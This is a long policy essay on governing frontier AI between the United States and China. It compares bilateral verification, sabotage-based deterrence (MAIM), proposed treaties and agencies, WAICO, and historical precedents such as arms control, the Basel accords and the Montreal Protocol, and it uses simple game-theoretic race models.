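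Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, when he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview he gave a narrower version, which covered only major military operations. A drone that chose its own target in a minor skirmish would break the first version but not the second. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention any military understanding, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

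| Reported outcome | Who has stated it |
|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Both governments, in writing |
| Communication channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in writing |
| Joint prevention of AI misuse | Wang Yi |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | Bessent, as an expectation |
| Minimum guardrails | Trump, in an interview |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent, in an interview |

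In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. The later understanding that Bessent described covers far more military activity, but so far he is the only source for it.

There is no clear public record of a separate session of the dialogue in November. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, the governments had not announced a date for one. Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue, so the presidents' conversation there may have been the November session. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

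The incident channel also lacks published procedures. EconoTimes points out that nobody has said who would staff it, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. Without a reporting threshold, American officials might reasonably have kept quiet about an accident like the Australian one, which seems to have done little harm. Chinese officials could then have found the intrusion themselves and wondered why the Americans had not reported it.

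These arrangements are the beginnings of the loosest form of coordination. Supporters can reply that American and Soviet cooperation on nuclear arms began similarly, with a hotline between Washington and Moscow in 1963 and the first treaty limits on long-range nuclear missiles in 1972. But the same nine-year gap would put the first limits on AI in 2035, and AI is changing much faster than missiles did.

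### How two rivals can check each other

The United States and the Soviet Union never trusted each other to keep promises about nuclear weapons, and they built a system of checks without involving an international agency.

The United States and the Soviet Union at first relied on satellites to check each other's compliance with arms control agreements. In the 1972 agreements, each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its missiles from them. Satellite images let each side count the other's silos and watch submarines being built, but did not show the inside of a factory or how many warheads a missile carried.

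Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors confirm it. For 13 years, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

Later treaties relied heavily on data exchange. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers, with locations, and updated them twice a year. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year to check the other's bases against the lists. If a state cheated at a tenth of the sites on a long list, inspectors who picked 18 at random would have about an 85% chance of visiting at least one of the bad sites (1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85). Random inspection works only for declared sites, so each side still needed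 satellites and spies to look for others.

No outside judge settled disputes between Washington and Moscow. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke a treaty on missile defence. Moscow denied the violation for years, agreed in September 1989 to take the radar down and admitted the violation a month later. A later dispute ended the INF Treaty. Washington accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile that the treaty banned, Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019. New START's inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, and that treaty expired in February 2026.

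This record supports the bilateral view by showing that, despite critics' doubts, deeply hostile states can verify limits on their most important weapons for decades without an international agency, provided both want the limits to last.

Some of these methods would also work for AI. A data centre large enough to train a frontier model is about as hard to hide from a satellite as a missile base. The two governments could exchange lists of these sites, with the number and type of chips in each, and inspectors could then compare serial numbers.

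The next step is harder, because the same chips can serve customers one day and train a new model the next. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to tell the difference in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights they were working on, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would take fingerprints from a sample of chips and check them against the record by repeating small parts of the training. If a fingerprint did not match any declared run, the developer would have to explain why.

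The method depends on knowing where the chips are. Smuggled chips may make up about a third of the computing power in China, according to Epoch AI's middle estimate. Beijing would have to declare hardware that Chinese companies obtained in violation of American export controls, and it would want Washington to promise not to use the declaration to punish those companies or their suppliers.

A compute limit, unlike a warhead limit, also becomes less restrictive as methods improve. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given capability every year, then after three years a developer could stay under a cap of 10^26 FLOP and build a system that would once have required 8 × 10^26. The two states would have to keep negotiating lower caps.

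Another difficulty is that inspections could expose secrets. A New START inspector could count the warheads on a missile while a cover hid their design, but an inspector who repeats part of a training run may need access to the code and data that competitors most want to steal. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests in EconoTimes that cooperation might start with sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information. That would be useful for learning about risks, but probably not enough to verify a limit on training.

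Verification is therefore most plausible for the number of chips and the size of the largest training runs. It is much less plausible for how a company uses a finished model internally, because that use needs far less hardware and can look like ordinary business. A secret copy of the weights would be even harder to find, since it fits on a few storage drives.

The INF Treaty also shows that a bilateral agreement can depend on other countries. Some of the missiles were in West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, so inspectors needed those governments' consent as well. American companies run data centres in many countries. If an AI treaty covered only those on American soil, a forbidden training run could be carried out at one abroad. Covering the others would require the host countries' agreement.

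### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

Two rivals might also restrain each other without promising anything. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state about to build superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly every intellectual task) might use it to dominate its rival or might lose control of it. Either could be fatal to the rival, so the rival would have a strong reason to wreck the project first.

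Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if the United States or China made a bid for dominance in AI, its rival could sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. The rival might begin with spying and use insiders to quietly spoil a training run. If that failed, it could launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power supply or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. A government that expected this would see little point in making a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think the two states are already in roughly this position, and they want governments to stabilise it by making clear which projects would provoke which response.

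The idea is attractive to anyone who doubts WILL, because it requires the two governments only to fear each other, not to be public-spirited. It also suggests a danger in current American policy. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, but by the logic of MAIM, a large enough lead would invite an attack.

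Still, nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an unmistakable act, whereas a government that wants to stop superintelligence has to decide when a rival's progress has become intolerable. AI may take over AI research gradually, with no clear point at which the danger begins. A government that waits for proof may be too late, but acting on a rumour may mean attacking an ordinary commercial product.

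Sabotage might also achieve little. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and went on to enrich more uranium than before. An attack on a data centre would destroy expensive chips, but the researchers would keep their knowledge and probably a copy of the model. An attacker who had to repeat the operation every few months would eventually fail or get caught.

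Using force to stop AI development in either country would mean a conflict with a nuclear power. Bombing a data centre in Virginia would be an act of war. Cyberattacks seem safer, but training runs often fail for ordinary technical reasons, and a government that expects sabotage may blame its rival for an accident.

The threat of sabotage also undermines the inspections described above. A list of data centres would help a saboteur as much as an inspector, so a government that fears attack has a reason to hide and scatter its chips. During the Cold War, each side could reveal the location of its silos partly because it had submarines that the other could not find. AI developers have no good equivalent. Governments might have to choose between threatening each other's data centres and inspecting them, unless they use the threat only to get both sides to negotiate.

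Even a stable MAIM would cover only bids for dominance. It would do nothing about a released model that helps a criminal in a third country, because neither state would risk a war over that.

### The bank-capital accords of 1987 and 1988

Bank regulation is a good test of how long an agreement between two states can last without including others. A bank's capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs its losses before depositors lose anything. Banks with less capital can lend more cheaply but fail more easily. In the 1980s, after bad loans to Latin America had hurt many banks, American and British regulators wanted their banks to hold more capital. The banks objected that foreign competitors, above all the Japanese, would undercut them. AI developers make much the same complaint about national limits.

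Talks on a common standard for bank capital were dragging on in the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from a dozen mostly rich countries. In January 1987 the American and British regulators bypassed the committee and announced a joint proposal. They supervised two of the world's main financial centres and could make it hard for foreign banks with too little capital to do business there. Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors, in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998), give this threat a central place in their explanation of what followed. Japan reached an agreement with the United States and Britain later that year. In July 1988 the whole committee adopted an accord that required international banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk, by the end of 1992.

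The arrangement between Washington and London lasted about eighteen months. It broke a deadlock that the larger group could not, which is a point in favour of starting with two states. But they could not limit it to two countries, because many of the competitors they worried about were based elsewhere.

The United States and China are in a better position in this respect because they host nearly all the frontier developers. No third country has a company that could quickly take business from an American or Chinese lab that slowed down. The pressure to widen an agreement would grow as developers elsewhere caught up, so a bilateral deal might last several years before it faced the problem the bankers faced immediately.

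In other ways the comparison makes the bilateral case look stronger than it is. The United States and Britain were close allies, and both already wanted safer banks. They could also read a bank's accounts, whereas there is no agreed way yet to measure how dangerous a model is. Even so, banks soon learned to meet the rule without becoming much safer, by moving into assets with low risk weights. Developers could similarly get around a limit on training compute, for example by using more compute when the model is running.

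The Basel Accord also offers little evidence that a supranational body is needed. The Basel Committee had no legal authority over its members, and each country wrote the standard into its own law. More than a hundred countries eventually adopted it, most of which were not on the committee in 1988. This suggests that an American-Chinese agreement could spread widely without any institution above the two states, especially if access to their models or chips depended on compliance.

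The countries that joined early had some influence on the terms. Japanese banks owned large blocks of shares that had risen in value, and the accord let banks count 45% of such unrealised gains towards part of their capital. Japan could bargain for this because its banks were among the largest in the world. Most countries that later had to accept an American-Chinese accord on AI would have no such bargaining power, although the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea might, since frontier developers need their machines, chips and memory.

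## The case for an international body above the two states

Most countries would have little say in an agreement on AI between the United States and China, although it would affect them. Supporters of an international body want it to give those countries a voice. They also want it to do three other jobs that they think the two governments cannot do, separately or together.

An international body could settle disputes between the United States and China. When Washington accused Moscow of breaking a missile treaty, each side decided for itself whether the accusation was true, and the disputes lasted for years.

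An international body could check compliance in a way that both states trust. If the two states inspected each other's training runs, they might learn valuable secrets, whereas inspectors who answered to neither government could report only whether a run had stayed within the agreed limit.

An international body could bring in other countries that begin to host frontier AI development, which a promise between the United States and China would not bind. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. They thought that if the two countries paused together without worldwide enforcement, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

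Finally, an international body could represent people who bear the risk but have no vote in the United States or China. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made this argument in Shanghai in July 2026, saying "Every nation needs a seat at the table," according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

The two governments could hire a mediator or an inspectorate and still make every decision themselves. But representation requires that someone else can sometimes refuse what both governments want.

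### A good deal for both hosts and a bad one for the world

COVERAGE, the premise that two well-controlled host states protect everyone else, can fail even if both governments act rationally and keep every promise to each other. Suppose they decide together whether to let their developers release a powerful new kind of model. In this invented example, the release is worth 30 units to each host but adds a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would do 1,000 units of harm to each host and 5,000 to the rest of the world.

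| | Gain | Expected loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each host state | 30 | 10 | +20 |
| Rest of the world | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| Whole world | 60 | 70 | −10 |

Both hosts would go ahead, and the world as a whole would be worse off. A bilateral agreement would not help, because both already favor going ahead. With these numbers, they would accept any added risk below 3%, but anything above about 0.86% (60 ÷ 7,000) is too high for the world as a whole.

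The example assumes that other countries gain nothing from the release, which is unrealistic because most users of American AI live abroad. If those countries gained more than 10, the total would be positive, but they would still lose on balance unless they gained more than 50.

The hosts' own losses also matter. A government that expected a catastrophe to kill its whole population would presumably put its loss far above 1,000. Above 3,000, it would refuse the release for selfish reasons. COVERAGE therefore looks weakest for disasters that the host states expect to survive, such as a wave of cyberattacks on hospitals and banks in countries with few people to defend them.

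Compensation rules and payments from other countries are possible alternatives to a world regulator. If each host had to pay half of the foreign damage, its expected costs would rise by 25 and it would lose 5 by going ahead. But a state ruined by a disaster could pay little of the compensation it had promised. Other countries could instead pay the hosts to hold back. The hosts would give up 40 between them and the others would avoid an expected loss of 50, so any total payment between 40 and 50 would leave everyone better off. However, someone would have to collect the money from nearly 200 governments, each of which would prefer the others to pay.

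### What twenty non-host jurisdictions have enacted

Non-host governments can try to protect themselves with their own laws. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills of twenty such jurisdictions for provisions on general-purpose AI, excluding defence and national security. By 30 July 2026 they had found 382 provisions in 101 documents. The provisions cover risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents, and sixteen jurisdictions cover at least three of these subjects. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and very few of those bind the company that builds the model.

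The gap is clearest in testing. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six are binding, and only two apply to the model's developer. One is in the European Union's AI Act, which requires adversarial testing of models that carry systemic risk but does not require an outside tester. The other is Article 30 of South Korea's AI law. The paper's abstract mentions only the EU duty, but its detailed count includes the Korean one.

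Reporting duties are weaker still. Outside the EU, no binding rule in force requires developers to report a serious incident with their models. South Korea's reporting rule is voluntary and applies to financial companies that use AI. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the European AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. The British institute that helped test Anthropic's Fable has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit.

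Most prohibitions also apply too late to affect how developers build a model. Schwab and colleagues counted 90 that forbid a use and 24 that forbid a capability. A developer's choice of training data and safety measures largely determines whether a model can produce sexual images of children. Once it can, users may produce them anywhere, and enforcing a law against that use depends on catching each user. More than half of the prohibitions do not specify who should detect a breach.

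These figures show that non-host governments have done little to bind developers, but the EU has shown that they can. Schwab and colleagues think other governments could close many of their gaps without waiting for an international agreement. They also report a disagreement about how far one market's rules can influence models elsewhere. Some argue that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and just prepare more paperwork for Europe. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much.

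A single jurisdiction can't easily piece together evidence scattered across many countries. If the same fault caused a minor failure in each of thirty countries, their governments might never connect the cases. None of the twenty jurisdictions has given any institution the job of combining incident reports across developers and models. An international office could do that without any authority over states, and it would give all of them better feedback.

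International law does not fill the gap either. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, opened for signature in September 2024, covers AI systems in general and imposes no duties specific to the capabilities of general-purpose models. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions negotiated or signed it.

### A treaty to stop the largest training runs

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They believe that developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe and that a mistake could kill everyone. Their draft treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which might take decades.

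The United States and China would lead a coalition that any state could join. They would be the first two members of its Executive Council, which would make decisions by consensus. A technical body under a Director-General would run the system from day to day. The Director-General could tighten some limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the council's approval.

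The treaty would regulate training runs by size:

| Total training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developer reports code and data in advance; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve; only listed techniques |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The upper limit is a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model and about a third of the compute that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not use more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further.

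To enforce these limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each member would place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility and send the technical body a list with serial numbers. The cutoff of 16 follows from the compute limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so someone with a small hidden cluster could easily reach the lower threshold but would find the upper one impractical. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to their destination.

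Better training methods would weaken these limits, as they would any cap on compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The treaty would therefore ban research into more efficient training of general-purpose models, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips. Officials would interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

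States that stayed outside could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The other members would promise not to treat this as aggression. A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but only after giving up or disabling its larger chip clusters.

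This design would handle the job of bringing in new host states mainly by preventing new ones from arising, and it would do much less for the other three jobs. A surprise inspection needs consensus on the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. The technical body would also have to pass everything it learned to both governments, which would give up the main advantage of neutral inspectors. The two founding members could amend the treaty by themselves, while other members could only send them recommendations.

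The proposed coalition would therefore be a supranational body for every country except the United States and China, which host frontier AI. Between those two, it would be a bilateral agreement, though one administered by a large staff. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as a reflection of who has power over AI, and they leave room for more council members. If superintelligence would kill everyone, the two governments would have enough reason to protect the rest of the world. But if the danger were more like the one in the invented example, they could agree to accept it and nobody else could stop them.

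The design also assumes that limits on training are enough. When Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025, existing models did not clearly seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. They warned that the longer governments waited, the harder it would be to monitor how people used finished models. AI now does a growing share of research at the leading companies, so a treaty signed today would probably need this more intrusive monitoring of use from the start.

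### Certified countries and their access to chips

Other proposals would allow frontier AI but require every country that develops it to meet a common standard. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, much as ICAO audits how well states oversee aviation. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries and could also refuse to sell them chips.

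*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) uses nuclear governance as the model for an international AI body. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities and promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gives countries a reason to accept these inspections, because its members may not export nuclear material to states that don't accept them. Belfield proposes an agency and a trade rule for AI that would support each other in the same way.

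Each country would begin with its own regulator. Developers would notify it before a frontier training run and would later have to submit a risk assessment and get approval. The regulator would also check developers' security, audit large data centres and have independent experts test models before release.

Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would write common safeguards and monitor whether countries and companies followed them. Like the IAEA, it would also help poorer countries use AI. Trager and colleagues wanted their organisation to judge only countries, but Belfield's agency would also check individual companies and data centres, at first remotely and perhaps later with its own inspectors.

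Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to sell large numbers of advanced chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. A country could regain access by improving its rules. The penalty could work quickly, because new chips are so much better than old ones that a developer cannot rely on a stockpile for long.

To make smuggling harder, every advanced chip would have an identity number in a shared registry. The chip could also reply to coded messages, and the delay would show roughly where it is. No signal travels faster than light, so if a reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than about 1,500 kilometres from the sender.

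Belfield defends the nuclear comparison against critics who object that AI is software, which people can copy and hide. Belfield argues that this is true of a finished model but not of the hardware that trains it. Each controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Belfield accepts that this advantage would shrink if developers learned to train frontier models with far less hardware or across many small sites.

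The scheme does better than MIRI's treaty at admitting new host states, because a country could develop frontier AI once it met the standard. But it would be much harder to use against existing host states. Washington is very unlikely to cut off chips to its own companies, and the other countries in the supply chain take part in today's export controls partly to stay close to Washington.

Belfield expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China, because of general hostility, fear of espionage and Chinese anger over the export controls. Until China joined, the agency could not settle disputes between the two states. But the scheme could give China a reason to join. The existing controls deny it advanced chips whatever its safety rules, while certification would let it earn access. Washington would have to accept that a safer China might also become a stronger competitor.

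Building such an agency could also take a long time. The IAEA, founded in 1957, did not agree on its standard terms for inspections until the early 1970s.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China is already setting up a very different international AI organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres at the ceremony. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The United States, which rejects global governance of AI, did not sign.

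In November China became the first country to ratify the agreement, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reports. The organisation had 38 founding members by then, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*. It was not yet fully operational.

Under its founding agreement, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) will promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China says the organisation will concentrate on practical partnerships and building skills and capacity in developing countries. Xinhua's accounts mention no power to inspect a developer, license a training run or delay a model.

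WAICO could still be useful. Many governments have little expertise in AI, and if WAICO trains their officials, they will be better able to protect hospitals and banks from misuse. WAICO also gives dozens of countries a formal place to raise complaints with China. But membership does not let Indonesia or Brazil stop a Chinese company from releasing a model, and it gives them no influence over American companies.

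A new international body could also deepen the division between the United States and China. The Carnegie researchers' proposed coalition of democracies would exclude China, and WAICO has begun without the United States. If most countries joined one or the other, there would be two international organisations, each centred on a host state, and still no body above both states.

### The ozone treaty

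The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most encouraging precedent for an international regime. It dealt with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs damage the ozone layer, which protects people everywhere from ultraviolet radiation. Production was concentrated, as frontier AI development is now. Companies in the United States and Western Europe made most of the world's supply, and the American company Du Pont alone made about a quarter.

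A deal among the few CFC producers would have been simpler, but factories could have opened in other countries. The Montreal Protocol therefore restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from them and later had to stop exporting CFCs to them. A non-member could be exempted if the members found that it was complying anyway. Belfield proposes a similar arrangement for chips.

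The protocol also made joining attractive. Developing countries got ten extra years to meet the limits, and in 1990 richer members set up a fund to pay for the change to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and eventually every UN member state joined.

The protocol has real but narrow authority over states. If its members cannot reach consensus on a faster phase-out of a chemical they already control, a two-thirds vote can bind them all. That majority must include most of the developing countries that vote and most of the developed ones. In practice, members have decided by consensus, but no country has a veto like the one MIRI's treaty would give the two host states.

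The regime later survived a serious violation in China, the country that had become the main concern. Worldwide production of CFC-11, used mainly in foam, was supposed to have ended by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that its concentration in the air was falling more slowly than expected, and concluded that someone was probably making it again. An environmental group then found Chinese foam factories that used it. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell sharply.

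Scientists, rather than international inspectors, discovered the violation. They could detect it from outside China because the gas drifted into the air over South Korea. A secret training run leaves no such trace, so an AI agency would depend far more on access that the host state could refuse.

The producers also had less to lose. Chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes for CFCs, and no military expected CFCs to give it a decisive advantage in war. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a US government analysis that found cutting CFCs would benefit the United States far more than it cost, even if no other country acted. In the invented example, by contrast, each host gains by going ahead. The Montreal Protocol shows that trade limits and money can turn a deal among a few producers into a worldwide regime, but it is much weaker evidence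 that a regime can make powerful states give up something they want to keep.

### An agency with borrowed power

The main objection to an international body is that it would have only the power that Washington and Beijing chose to lend it. Either government could ignore a decision it strongly disliked, or leave. The United States disabled the World Trade Organization's appeals court without leaving the organization, by blocking the appointment of new judges until, in December 2019, too few remained to hear a case.

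An international body can change what governments do even if its power is borrowed from them. The United States and China might each accept limits they disliked in return for the same limits on the other, and inspectors already inside the data centres would notice if either stopped complying. In 1992 IAEA inspectors took samples in North Korea and found that its plutonium did not match what it had declared. The agency could not force its way into the sites it wanted to see, and North Korea eventually built nuclear weapons, but other governments knew of the problem fourteen years before the first test. Even a few months' warning that the United States or China had broken a limit on AI could be valuable.

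This reply works well for disputes and inspections, since each host state has its own reasons to want reliable information about the other. The two governments could also start small. Scher and colleagues suggest beginning with American-Chinese declarations and secure communication channels, moving on to annual confidential reports on the most dangerous systems, and only later creating a treaty with many members. Someone who wants an international body can therefore support the current dialogue between Washington and Beijing as a first step.

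The reply is much weaker for representation. Two governments that both gain from a risky release have no obvious reason to create an institution that could stop them. In the invented example, other countries would have to offer the hosts something worth more than 40 in total, or threaten to withhold something of that value. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea may have that much leverage, and large markets such as the EU have some. So far, the countries in the chip supply chain have used their leverage mostly to help one host state restrict the other.

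## Whether competition between the two states weakens control inside each

WILL, the premise that each host state will use its powers adequately, depends on how each government weighs a lead in AI against the chance of a disaster.

### A model with two governments

Suppose the United States and China each choose between strict and lax control of their frontier developers. If one is lax while the other is strict, the lax state gains a lead worth L and the strict state loses L. If both are lax, their advantages cancel out. Each lax state also adds a probability r of a catastrophe in which each state would lose C.

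Lax control always improves a state's competitive position by L, because the state either gains a lead or cancels its rival's. It also adds rC to the state's expected losses. A state therefore benefits from lax control when L is greater than rC.

Suppose a state gains 10 (L) by relaxing its controls, but doing so adds a 2% chance (r) of a loss of 1,000 (C). The expected loss is 20, twice the gain, so each state does best by keeping strict control whatever the other does. Neither government would need an agreement or an international body to stay strict.

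If r is 0.5%, going lax still gains 10 but costs only 5:

| | China strict | China lax |
|---|---|---|
| United States strict | US 0, China 0 | US −15, China +5 |
| United States lax | US +5, China −15 | US −10, China −10 |

Each state now does better by going lax, whatever the other does. Each ends at −10, although each would have had 0 if both had stayed strict. The smaller danger leads to the worse result because it doesn't give either government enough reason to stay strict.

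Whether national control is enough therefore depends on what each government believes about r. If the true risk is 2% but both governments believe it is 0.5%, both will choose lax rules and actually end at −40. Convincing evidence that the risk is 2% would lead each to tighten its rules out of self-interest. If the risk really is 0.5%, better evidence won't help, and each government needs some assurance about what the other is doing.

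L also depends on what a government believes. A government that expects the first superintelligence to let its owner dominate the world might set L at 500. It would then choose lax controls at any risk below 50%.

The model is too pessimistic in one respect because it has the two governments choose only once. They might instead choose again every year, after seeing what the other did. With r at 0.5%, a state that went lax would gain 5 in the first year, but if its rival then followed, it would lose 10 in every later year. Most governments would find that a bad trade. Restraint could then last without a treaty, as long as each side noticed the other's laxness quickly and a single year's lead did not decide the contest.

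### What formal work on races adds

The worst case is a race in which the first to finish takes everything. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race between several teams. Each team has a capability drawn at random from a fixed range and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

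Teams also have a level of *enmity*, which measures how much they mind a rival's success. At 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes a little more likely to win, and to cause a disaster if it does. The two effects balance at a safety level of µ/(en), capped at 1, where µ is the width of the capability range, e is enmity and n is the number of teams. Safety falls with more teams or more enmity, and rises with a wider range of capability because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

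Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more. For two teams and µ = 1, which makes abandoning all safety worth as much as the largest possible gap in skill, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

In both columns, risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak cuts back on safety to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind does so to stay ahead.

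Dialogue between Washington and Beijing might speed up the race if officials show each other how advanced their models are. But Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race doesn't include inspections or promises, and the harmful information in it is about capability. The two governments could compare safeguards, or agree on common tests and keep the scores private, without revealing who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues also thought that less hostile teams might agree to be more careful than the race would otherwise allow.

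*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when a state would deploy a technology before learning to use it safely. Two states gain knowledge over time, and each can deploy or wait in every period. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's odds of winning, but it also raises the chance of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike. A state that waits long enough can master the technology and use it without danger. Both states would rather lose the race than suffer the disaster. Where the model allows several outcomes, the paper analyzes the least dangerous one.

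They found that making a technology safer can raise the total risk. In one of their examples, where enmity between the two states is fairly low, both always deploy the most powerful version they have if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%. Just above that, the state that is behind prefers to wait, and above about 20% the leader waits too. An improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to deploy instead of waiting.

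The same thing happens in the two-state model. If safety research cut r from 1.5% to 0.7%, both states would switch from strict to lax, and the chance of a catastrophe would rise from zero to about 1.4%. If researchers got r down to 0.1%, the chance of a catastrophe would be only 0.2%, so a large enough improvement is still worth having. In very hostile races, even small improvements tend to help because the states are already taking the risk.

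Another result is that the state that is behind holds back if it has little chance of winning. If it is hostile and has a fair chance of winning, but only by cutting corners on safety, it may gamble, and the total risk would fall if it caught up. American chip controls could therefore make China either more careful or more reckless, depending on how much chance of winning they leave it. Stafford and colleagues warn against turning this into a general policy of widening or narrowing gaps. They would rather reduce enmity, because more enmity never makes a race safer in their model.

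In a related model, *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) found that two states can sometimes sustain a self-enforcing pact in which the one that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If winning is worth a lot, the pact works only when the gap between the two states is moderate. Current American policy offers China no such bargain.

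### Officials and companies that cite China

Many people in both countries reason as the models predict. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, collected examples for *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a state should impose safety rules only after it has a secure lead.

President Trump described AI safeguards as a threat to American technological leadership. OpenAI warned the White House in March 2025 of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google said policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. That year, members of Congress tried to stop US states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters said America would otherwise lose the race to China. But the argument does not always work, and the Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1.

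The reasoning is similar in China. Abiri cites another legal scholar, Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that Chinese officials keep AI rules "strategically lenient" because they do not want to hold the country's companies back. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, wrote in September 2026 that AI would probably soon match him at his speciality. He kept working on it anyway, reasoning that other companies' models would advance even if he slacked off.

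Companies have commercial reasons to dislike regulation, so their talk about China is weak evidence that China is their real concern. It would be more telling if developers asked for strict rules and their government refused because of China, and something close to that happened in the second half of 2026.

### The reception of Amodei's plan

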